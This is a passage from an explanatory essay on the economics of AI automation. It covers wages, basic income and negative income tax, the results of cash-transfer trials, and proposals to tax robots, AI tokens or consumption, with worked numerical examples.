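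Total wages do not fall in this model. If a representative thousand workers moved to a zone without AI, they could carry on as before and produce as much as they used to earn. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. But competitive markets in the AI economy already get as much output as possible from the available resources, so the workers' pay there must be at least as high as before.

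As Restrepo acknowledges, the argument fails if the zone needs other scarce resources, because it would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. It would also have to compete for equipment, since anyone who could build ovens for the zone might earn more by building data centres. Even in Restrepo's model, only total wages are protected, so a person whose rare skill AI learns to copy can lose a large part of their pay. The loss is gradual if a shortage of computers was holding automation back, but sudden if software was.

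Labour's share of income still falls almost to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, while all the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Wages could stay at their old level while nearly all the growth went to the owners of computers.

All these results depend on machines being able to do every kind of work affordably. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that if physical work remains much more expensive to automate than mental work, labour can keep a positive share of income however much compute grows. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that people will still have to check what AI does. As with the insurance clerk, the cost of checking would support wages, but only until AI could check its own work as reliably as people can.

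### Who should stop working first

If wages fall a long way, a society also has to decide who should go on working. Korinek and Juelfs start with the most a person could earn by working and the income that person has without working, from savings, property or benefits. If the total is less than the cost of living, the person dies. Otherwise, the person works if the pay is worth the lost free time. The more other income someone has, the higher their reservation wage, which is the lowest wage they will work for.

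For example, suppose essentials cost $15,000 a year, and a person will work only if full-time pay exceeds what is left of their other income after paying for essentials.

| Income without work | Possible earnings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $8,000 | Cannot survive |
| $5,000 | $30,000 | Works out of need |
| $25,000 | $30,000 | Works by choice |
| $50,000 | $30,000 | Does not work |

Automation can move someone to the first row by cutting what they could earn, or to the last row if they own some of the machines or receive a large enough benefit.

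Korinek and Juelfs then consider which people should work if a society wants the highest total wellbeing and counts everyone equally. Suppose a surgeon produces $100 an hour and a cashier $5, and both like free time equally. In a poor society, an hour of free time might be worth $3 of extra goods, so both should work. In a richer one, where people already have most of what they need, it might be worth $10. If the cashier stops working, society then loses $5 of goods and gains free time worth $10. The surgeon should stop only when free time is worth more than $100 an hour, so the cashier has what economists call a comparative advantage in leisure.

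In this ideal arrangement, everyone receives the same income, so the cashier is better off than the surgeon, who has less free time. No real government could run an economy this way, because surgeons would have good reason to hide their skills. Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge that their calculation ignores incentives and use it as a benchmark.

Who should stop working depends on job satisfaction as well as productivity. People who love their work enough should keep doing it even if it produces nothing. The first to stop should be those whose work is both unproductive and unpleasant. A benefit smaller than their old pay would fully compensate them, since they would also gain free time. Korinek and Juelfs cite a Gallup finding that nearly 85% of employees worldwide, and 65% in the United States, are not engaged in their work, and suggest that these employees belong to this group.

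That seems hasty, because someone can be bored at work and still miss the routine and company when it ends. Korinek and Juelfs themselves cite research showing that job loss harms people's health, friendships and families, and their children's education.

### When work deserves a subsidy

Such harms justify paying people to work only if workers leave them out of their own decisions. Someone who enjoys the company at work already has a reason to keep the job. But a worker may ignore benefits to other people or underestimate the benefits to themselves. The right subsidy in Korinek and Juelfs's model is

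subsidy = benefit to other people + (true personal benefit − personal benefit the worker expects)

Suppose an hour of a cashier's work is worth $2 to other people because it helps keep the neighbourhood stable. It also gives the cashier $3 worth of structure and company, but the cashier expects only $1 worth. The right subsidy is $4 an hour, which is the $2 benefit to others plus the $2 benefit the cashier doesn't expect. If work does more harm than good to others, for example through traffic or a race for status, the subsidy becomes a tax.

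These amounts are hard to measure, and people disagree about what work is good for. Korinek and Juelfs also doubt that the benefits have to come from work. Retirement makes people happier on average, even though retirees, like the unemployed, have no job. But retirees have an income, a respected reason for not working, and clubs and customs of their own. If everyone could retire in this way, much of the harm from joblessness might disappear. Korinek and Juelfs accept that this could take a generation, and that governments might meanwhile support jobs for those who want them.

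Phelps took the opposite view, that most people can find fulfilment only through work. Oren Cass, founder of the think tank American Compass, agrees that work should come first. According to the Harvard Ash Center, Cass wants to replace part of traditional welfare with a wage subsidy and give generous support to people who cannot work. He argues that a safety net cannot make up for a lack of decently paid jobs, and that benefits for people without work penalise those who take low-wage jobs.

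The two sides disagree partly about human nature and partly about how much work will be worth. At $5 an hour, the cashier needs a $3 subsidy to reach the $8 cost of living. If the cashier's free time is worth $2 an hour, the job makes society $3 an hour better off, and a subsidy that requires work makes sense. If the work were worth only 50 cents an hour, the subsidy would have to be $7.50, and the job would leave society $1.50 an hour worse off unless it had other benefits. Cass's case is therefore strongest while automation is incomplete.

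The experiment with Rohingya refugees suggests that the other benefits can be large. But most of the refugees given work were willing to work for a time without pay. People who are willing to do that do not need a work requirement, though they need somebody to organise the work.

Wage subsidies and unconditional support also affect other workers differently. A wage subsidy draws people into work, which lets employers pay less. Unconditional support lets some people leave bad jobs, so employers have to offer better pay or conditions to those who remain. Korinek and Juelfs call this a multiplier effect. It gets weaker as machines improve, because employers can replace workers who leave with machines instead of paying more.

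### Basic income and negative income tax

A basic income goes to everyone, whatever they earn. A negative income tax, which Milton Friedman made famous, goes only to people with low incomes, and shrinks as they earn more. For example, it might guarantee $12,000 a year and withdraw 50 cents for each dollar of earnings:

payment = $12,000 − 50% × earnings, until the payment reaches zero at $24,000

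A basic income can produce the same result if the government pays everyone $12,000 and taxes the first $24,000 of earnings at 50%. The table leaves out all other taxes.

| Earnings | Negative income tax payment | Basic income | Tax to recover basic income | Final income under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| $12,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 |
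| $24,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| $60,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $60,000 |

The basic income looks far more expensive because the government pays $12,000 to well-paid people and then takes it back. The difference is mostly a matter of accounting, though a basic income has some practical advantages, since people receive it without first having to prove a low income and it carries less stigma.

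The two behave differently as unemployment rises. Suppose a country has 100 adults, each of whom either earns $60,000 or has no earnings.

| Adults without earnings | Negative income tax payments | Basic income payments | Recovered through tax | Net cost of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $60,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,140,000 | $60,000 |
| 50 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 100 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 |

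As the number of people out of work rises from five to a hundred, the bill for the negative income tax grows twentyfold. The bill for the basic income stays the same, but the tax that recovers it shrinks as jobs disappear, so the net cost rises just as fast. Each worker has to contribute about $630 a year when five people are out of work and $12,000 when fifty are, and when all hundred are out of work there are no workers left to pay.

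In 2016, 77% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal for a basic income. The discussion centred on paying each adult 2,500 francs a month, which the government estimated would cost 208 billion francs a year. About 128 billion of that would have come from deductions from people's earnings. Because the plan relied on wages for most of its funding, it would have failed if wages had fallen below the cost of living, as many supporters of basic income fear they will.

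Korinek and Juelfs calculate that paying every American $1,000 a month would use up almost all federal revenue. They think existing benefits, which go mainly to people in need, are a better use of money for now. Working out who needs help becomes less useful as more people lose their earnings. They therefore propose starting with a small basic income that grows automatically with income from sources other than labour.

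### How welfare states already support people without jobs

Paying people who do not work is already common. About half of Americans have no job at any one time, because they are children, students, pensioners, disabled, caring for someone or unemployed, and many of them receive public money. Bruenig argues that well-established social democratic policies can deal with AI's effects on the distribution of income, though its direct effects, for example on learning or friendship, may each need a new response. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* adds that scarce resources and worries about discouraging work limit taxes and safety nets today. Automation should ease both limits, since output would be higher and it would matter less if people stopped working.

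This argument is persuasive about administration, since a state that can send pensions to tens of millions of people could send them to everyone. But existing systems usually require a reason for not working, such as age or disability. A healthy 35-year-old American with no children and no recent job can get very little cash from the government. Extending pensions to this person would require a larger budget, a change in the law and a change in what voters think is fair.

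It would also require the consent of people who might no longer need anyone else's labour. Trammell is fairly optimistic about this. He expects most people eventually to live on investments or redistribution, and thinks full automation might even reduce inequality, because taxing robot owners would not discourage work the way taxing skilled people does today. One of his readers worried that if a few owners received most of the income, they would also gain political power and could weaken the welfare state. Economic models of wages cannot resolve this disagreement.

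### What the trials found

Several countries have tested unconditional or nearly unconditional payments.

| Trial | Payment | Effect on paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Four US experiments, 1968–1982 | Negative income tax for low-income families | Husbands worked about two weeks less a year; wives and single mothers about three |
| Finland, 2017–2018 | €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people | No measurable change in the first year; about six extra days in the second |
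| Texas and Illinois, 2020–2023 | $1,000 a month to 1,000 low-income people | About 1.3 hours less a week |
| Germany, 2021–2024 | €1,200 a month to 122 people living alone | No measurable change |
| Kenya, from 2018 | About 75 cents a day to all adults in chosen villages | No fall in total work; some moved from wage jobs to self-employment |

The American experiments, in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, rural Iowa and North Carolina, Gary, and Seattle and Denver, tested guarantees ranging from half the poverty line to well above it. Philip Robins (1985) compared their results in *A Comparison of the Labor Supply Findings from the Four Negative Income Tax Experiments*. Few husbands stopped working altogether. Wives, who worked fewer hours to begin with, cut their hours by a larger percentage, and young people worked about four weeks less. Some families under-reported their earnings to the researchers,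 so the true reductions were probably smaller.

David Price and Jae Song followed up on the Seattle and Denver families decades later in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (2018). Adults who had received a few years of payments later earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group, mostly between the ages of 50 and 60, which suggests that the payments led them to retire earlier. Their children did neither better nor worse than the comparison group's children.

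Finland's trial tested whether unemployed people would take jobs more readily if they could keep their benefit. Keeping it greatly increased what they gained from working, but Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen found no significant effect on employment in the first year (*Removing Welfare Traps*, 2022). The small gain in the second year is hard to interpret, because the government tightened the rules for ordinary benefits at the same time, and this affected the comparison group more. Recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group, but fewer than a third of them answered the survey.

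The most informative study of a large payment is an American one by OpenResearch, a non-profit organisation that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund. Recipients got $1,000 a month, which raised their average household income by about 40%, while a comparison group got $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients' labour force participation fell by 2 percentage points and that their income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,500 a year, or roughly 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure and did not find better jobs. A companion study found that stress and mental health improved in the first year but not afterwards.

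In Germany, recipients kept working about 40 hours a week, like the comparison group, and reported better mental health and greater life satisfaction. They were single people aged 21 to 40 on middle incomes, so the trial provides little evidence about parents or the long-term unemployed. With only 122 recipients, the trial could also have missed a fall in hours as small as the one in Texas and Illinois.

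The trials suggest that payments of this size lead people to work slightly less, and that few stop altogether. The evidence is much weaker on what people would do if the payments were permanent, because someone who receives money for three years still needs a job afterwards. In Seattle and Denver, families with a five-year guarantee cut their hours more than those with a three-year one. Kenya's trial is more informative because some villages will receive payments for twelve years, but its early results come from places far poorer than those where AI would replace office workers.

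Alaska has a permanent scheme that has paid every resident a yearly dividend from the state's oil fund since 1982. The dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000, far too little to live on. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no fall in overall employment in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend may have created jobs by increasing spending in local shops, an effect that an isolated trial would not detect.

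Trials also leave out the cost of the payments, since donors or taxpayers elsewhere provide the money. In Jaimovich and colleagues' model, basic income greatly reduced output, mainly because of the tax that funded it rather than the payment itself. All the trials took place where most recipients could earn a living. They tested whether people with reasonable jobs quit when they receive some extra money, so they don't show how people live when no job pays enough and nobody expects them to have one.

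### When this could happen

In January 2025, Barnett guessed that the chance of wages falling below subsistence was about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Most forecasts are about what machines will be able to do rather than about wages.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, collected forecasts from 2,778 of them in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave unaided machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. For machines becoming able to take over every occupation, the dates were 2037 and 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the answers ought to be close together, and the gap of nearly 70 years between the 50% dates suggests that few respondents had a firm view. A year earlier, the 50% dates were 2060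 and 2164, so researchers were bringing their forecasts forward quickly even before the more recent advances in AI.

Wages could fall below the cost of living before machines can do everything, if too little well-paid work remains for the people who need it, or stay above it for years afterwards, if the machines are expensive. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that if replacing a worker costs $1 billion at first, and the cost halves every two years, it takes 40 years to fall to $1,000. If the cost instead fell 13-fold each year, as Roodman and Bye measured for AI, the same drop would take less than five and a half years. But the faster rate applies only to software, not to the machinery a robot needs.

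## Taxing machines or slowing them down

A government can help workers compete with machines by making workers cheaper to employ, as a wage subsidy does, or by making machines more expensive. It might tax machines to raise money for people who have lost their jobs, or to slow automation so that fewer people lose them. The two aims conflict because the tax raises money only from machines that firms use despite it.

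### A tax and a subsidy compared

In the checkout example, the machine costs the supermarket $9 an hour and the cashier costs $14. The shop keeps the cashier if

tax on the machine + subsidy for the cashier ≥ $14 − $9

A $5 tax, a $5 subsidy, and $2.50 of each therefore affect this choice in the same way, but they differ in who pays.

| Policy | Cost to the shop per hour at the till | Cost to the government per hour of the cashier's work |
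|---|---|---|
| None (the shop uses the machine) | $9.00 | $0 |
| $5 subsidy | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| $2.50 subsidy and $2.50 tax | $11.50 | $2.50 |
| $5 tax | $14.00 | $0 |

Taxpayers pay for the subsidy, and shoppers still benefit from a cheaper checkout. Under the tax, the checkout costs as much as it would without the machine, so shoppers and the shop's owners bear the cost. The $5 tax also raises nothing, because the shop doesn't use the machine. A $4 tax would raise $4 an hour, but the cashier would lose their job.

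The cashier could also take a subsidy to another employer, such as the laundry, whereas a tax on checkout machines gives the laundry no reason to hire anyone.

### The objection to taxing inputs

The standard advice in economics is to tax what people earn or buy rather than the things firms use in production. It rests on a theorem Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Suppose the cashier could easily find other work worth $12 an hour after overheads. Keeping the cashier at the till then uses $12 of the cashier's time and $2 of other resources to save $9 of machine time, which wastes $5 an hour. The government would do better to let the shop install the machine, tax incomes or sales, and compensate the cashier out of the $5.

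However, the theorem assumes that the government can tax different kinds of workers at different rates even when they earn the same amount. In practice, a tax office can see that somebody earned $30,000, but not whether that person is a full-time clerk or a consultant who works two days a week. Several economists have asked whether a tax on machines could make up for this missing information.

### Workers who can no longer retrain

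*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) divides workers into routine ones, whom robots replace, and non-routine ones, whom robots make more productive. To help routine workers, the government has to give generous help to people with low incomes. But if routine workers earn $20 an hour and non-routine workers earn $40, a non-routine worker can get the same help by working twenty hours instead of forty. More generous help makes this more tempting.

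A robot tax narrows the pay gap between routine and non-routine workers. If it moved hourly wages to $21 for routine work and $36 for non-routine work, a non-routine worker would need to work more than 23 hours to earn as much as a full-time routine worker. Non-routine workers would then have less reason to cut their hours, so the government could afford to help routine workers more.

In the model, people choose their occupation before they start work and can't change it later. In a version of the paper from 2020, the best tax on robots is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the third. It falls to zero once the people who chose routine work before the policy began have retired, because generous help for later routine workers would discourage young people from learning other skills. For comparison, Rebelo and colleagues put the existing American tax rate on robots at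 about 1.8%.

The plan works only if people believe the tax will end. In every later decade, the government would be tempted to tax robots again to help whoever was then stuck in routine work.

AI that drafts reports also fits the model poorly, because it may replace the non-routine workers who benefit from automation in the model. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that AI that takes over mental work becomes worth taxing when the people who do that work start to consider switching to manual jobs.

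### Measuring the effect on wages

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, also assume that the tax office sees only incomes, but make no assumptions about which tasks robots do. Suppose the government raises the robot tax slightly and adjusts income tax so that people at every level of the pay scale are as well off as before. The robot tax was too low if this leaves the government with a surplus, and too high if it leaves a shortfall. At the best rate, a small change in the tax produces neither.

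That rate depends mainly on how robots change wages at each level of pay, which other economists have measured. Using evidence that includes Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of American commuting zones, Costinot and Werning calculate a tax of 1–3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT News' *Should we tax robots?*. An April 2022 draft gave 3.8–6.4%, so the figure is sensitive to the details of the calculation, but it is small either way. Werning told MIT News that people who imagine a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

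The best tax rate on robots may fall as they spread. Costinot points out that one more robot has little effect on inequality in an economy that already has many.

### Automation that runs too fast

Both of those arguments justify some waste for the sake of greater equality. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, find a reason to tax automation even if the government doesn't care about equality. They assume that displaced workers take time to find new work and can't borrow enough to get by until then.

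Firms compare present and future profits using the market interest rate. At 4%, a firm values $100 now as much as about $122 in five years. A displaced clerk with no savings might need money so badly that they value $100 now as much as $150 in five years. Delaying some automation gives such workers more income when they are short of money, in exchange for lower output later. Firms have no reason to take this into account, so they automate too fast.

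In a version of the model fitted to the American economy, the best tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls close to zero by year 25. With the tax, half of the automation takes 22 years to complete instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of a 0.8% rise in their consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, while society as a whole gains 0.2%.

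If displaced workers lack cash, the government could give or lend them some. Beraja and Zorzi accept that a government able to do this fully would not need the tax, but they calculate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average affected worker to do as much good as the tax. That is twice the most anyone could receive from the American wage insurance scheme.

### What a small tax can do

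The three taxes would make little difference to the supermarket, even if they applied to the machine's whole cost.

| Source | Best tax | Added to the $9 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | 5.1% in the first decade | 46 cents |
| Costinot and Werning | 1–3.7% | 9 to 33 cents |
| Beraja and Zorzi | 5–7% in the first decade | 45 to 63 cents |

Saving the cashier's job would take a tax of $5, or 56%. The rates in the table would save only jobs in which the machine is barely cheaper than the person. Delaying those machines sacrifices little output, so a small tax does little damage. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that the damage from a distorting tax tends to rise with the square of its rate. By that rule, a 56% tax would do more than a hundred times as much damage as a 5% tax.

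A larger tax might still make sense if layoffs harm other firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) starts from the fact that dismissed workers buy less. If there are ten equal firms and a layoff reduces spending by $1,000, the firm responsible loses only $100 of sales and its rivals lose $900. The best tax is the part that falls on rivals:

tax = lost spending × (1 − 1 ÷ number of firms)

This depends on the spending being lost. If the firm's owners spend the savings, or the central bank keeps total spending steady, the harm to rivals shrinks or disappears.

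A tax could also change which machines people invent. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that taxing technology that replaces workers encourages inventors to work instead on technology that makes workers more productive. But they find that the tax stops having this effect once machines have made most labour nearly worthless.

### A tax base that shrinks with wages

Bill Gates proposed a robot tax in 2017 to replace the taxes that displaced workers no longer pay. In Rebelo and colleagues' model, automation raises total output and tax revenue with it, so there is no shortfall to cover. Whether that holds in practice depends on how heavily the government taxes the income that replaces wages.

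For each hour a displaced cashier is out of work, the government loses the $1 of tax the cashier used to pay and spends $6 on benefits. The supermarket's profit rises by $5 if it doesn't cut its prices. America's 21% federal tax on corporate profits takes $1.05 of that, so the government is still $5.95 worse off.

Korinek and Lockwood work out how much a government could ever raise by taxing wages. People work less as the tax rises, so beyond some rate it brings in less money. In their model,

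most that wage taxes can raise, as a share of output = labour's share ÷ (1 + elasticity × labour's share)

The elasticity here is the percentage by which people work less when their take-home pay falls by 1%. The table uses an assumed value of 0.5.

| Labour's share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

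All American taxes now raise about 25% of output. If labour's share of output fell to 30%, even an 87% tax on wages could barely pay for today's government on its own. Korinek and Lockwood add that a smaller share of a much larger economy might still be more money. But if incomes from capital grew, people without capital would fall further behind, and the government would need other revenue to help them.

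### What to tax instead

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mostly on taxing consumption while people remain the main consumers. People pay such a tax when they spend, wherever the money came from. A 25% consumption tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth, so it still raises money when people live on dividends. Unlike an annual tax on ordinary investment returns, a consumption tax at a constant rate gives people no reason to save less.

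Raising all current American revenue this way would take a rate of about 37.5%. Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so Korinek and Lockwood combine the tax with an equal payment to everyone. At a 25% rate, someone who buys $20,000 of goods pays $5,000 in tax, and someone who buys $200,000 pays $50,000. If each receives $10,000, the first gains $5,000 overall and the second loses $40,000.

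Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents, which are profits above the minimum needed to make an investment worthwhile. Land and monopolies often produce rents. Taxing them doesn't discourage investment, but it is hard to tell a rent from a fair reward for taking a risk.

Their approach to AI follows from the objection to taxing inputs. They would tax a family's chatbot subscription but not an insurer's claims software. Such a tax could help support the clerk the software replaced, but it would not save the clerk's job.

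Much later, AI systems might own capital and spend most of what they produce on their own goals. A tax on human consumption would miss that spending, so Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the systems' capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. With other standard assumptions, it is about 11%.

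Tax changes on this scale have happened before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares the possible change to the introduction of the modern income tax in the early twentieth century and of value added tax in the second half of the century.

### Public stakes in AI companies

A government that owned shares in AI companies would receive more money if AI transformed the economy and less if it fell short of expectations. Korinek and Lockwood see this as a form of insurance, since the shares would pay most when revenue from wage taxes was lowest.

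Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would give the federal government a 50% share in leading AI companies (Bramwell, 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). Interest in the idea extends beyond the left. President Trump was preparing in June to discuss government stakes with the heads of AI companies (Garekar, 2026, *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*). OpenAI has described a public wealth fund without endorsing a specific plan, and Anthropic has made a case for giving every American an investment account.

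If a public fund owned half of a $1 trillion company and paid out 4% of its $500 billion stake each year, each American adult would receive about $75 a year. To pay each of them $1,000 a year, the fund would need nearly $7 trillion, so public stakes can't replace wages unless AI companies become far more valuable.

A one-off levy can't discourage investments that companies have already made, but investors may expect the government to impose another. Korinek and Lockwood consider an outright levy on existing wealth impractical for this reason, and suggest that governments use tax revenue to buy shares. Either way, the government would profit from automation, which could make it less willing to slow automation.

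### Proposals and laws in 2026

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, computer chips, data, AI companies and employers that automate. In the US Congress, Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that large technology companies finance an AI Horizon Fund for workers affected by AI (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren wants higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres. *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (Roll Call, 2026) describes other plans to tax data centres' energy or AI tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

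Governments have adopted much less. South Korea reduced a tax credit for investment in automation, a change often called the first robot tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions research suggesting that this could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. Beraja and Zorzi report that Nevada taxes autonomous vehicles and that Geneva's cantonal parliament has proposed taxing automated checkouts. The European Union considered a robot tax but did not enact one.

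### Brakes

Governments can also slow automation without taxing it. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls rules "brakes" if they gain time by limiting the automation of jobs without discouraging AI use in general. It recommends combining them with "steers", which influence employers' and workers' choices, "buffers" such as unemployment insurance, and "shifts" such as a shorter working week or public ownership of AI wealth.

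In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. A 2024 Californian law requires human judgement when algorithms help make sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer will pay for treatment, and several other states have copied it. New York legislators have introduced bills that would tax companies that replace workers, or deny those companies subsidies. Brookings classes these measures as "steers".

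A ban is less flexible than a tax. With an $8 tax, the supermarket would keep its cashier while the machine cost $9, but would switch to the machine if its price fell to $5. A ban would keep the cashier at the till even if the machine were free. Bans also raise no money, and the existing ones protect professionals more than cashiers.

Rules that require human judgement work more gradually, because they raise the cost of using AI. In the earlier example, the insurance clerk's job survived even when computing was free, if checking the AI's work cost $15 an hour. A law that required careful checks could have the same effect. But if one person could approve hundreds of decisions an hour, the law would protect very few jobs.

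### Deciding what to tax

A robot tax needs a definition of a robot. A self-service checkout replaces a cashier, but so does a barcode scanner that lets four cashiers do the work of five. If the tax covered only the checkout, shops would buy machines that fell just outside the definition.

A government could avoid having to define a robot by ending the tax advantages that machines have over people. Tax rules often let firms deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out, and deduct interest as well. Korinek and Lockwood note that equipment bought with borrowed money can end up with a negative tax rate, which amounts to a subsidy. Ending these advantages would not save the cashier's job, even if the government also abolished the employer's payroll tax.

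Tokens are easier to count than robots. *Position* (2026), a defence of token taxes, argues that officials could audit the taxes and that innovation would suffer little. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) objects that AI companies can redefine a token, and that prices fall too quickly for a fixed charge. If the price of a batch of tokens fell 13-fold in a year, from $10 to 77 cents, a $1 tax on it would rise from 10% of the price to 130%. A tax on AI companies' revenue avoids this problem, but would not cover a firm that runs a free model on its own computers.

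### Moving abroad and lost growth

Ricardo opposed discouraging machinery because capital would leave the country, and AI is easier to move than a power loom. Palmer Luckey, a technology entrepreneur, has argued that taxing American AI would make untaxed foreign models more attractive, and that enforcing the tax would require surveillance. The tax is most likely to push AI business abroad if it depends on where the computers are. If it depends on where the customer is, as sales taxes usually do, an American insurer pays the same tax whether the model runs in Ohio or overseas. The insurer could still move its claims office abroad, but a supermarket has to keep its tills near its shoppers.

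Slowing automation also leaves the economy smaller for a time. Beraja and Zorzi account for this and still find that a modest tax does more good than harm. But in their model, automation only makes existing kinds of production cheaper. If AI also speeds up research, delaying it would delay the discoveries that would have followed, and the loss could be much larger. A government could exempt research from the tax, but it would have to decide which of a company's uses of AI count as research.
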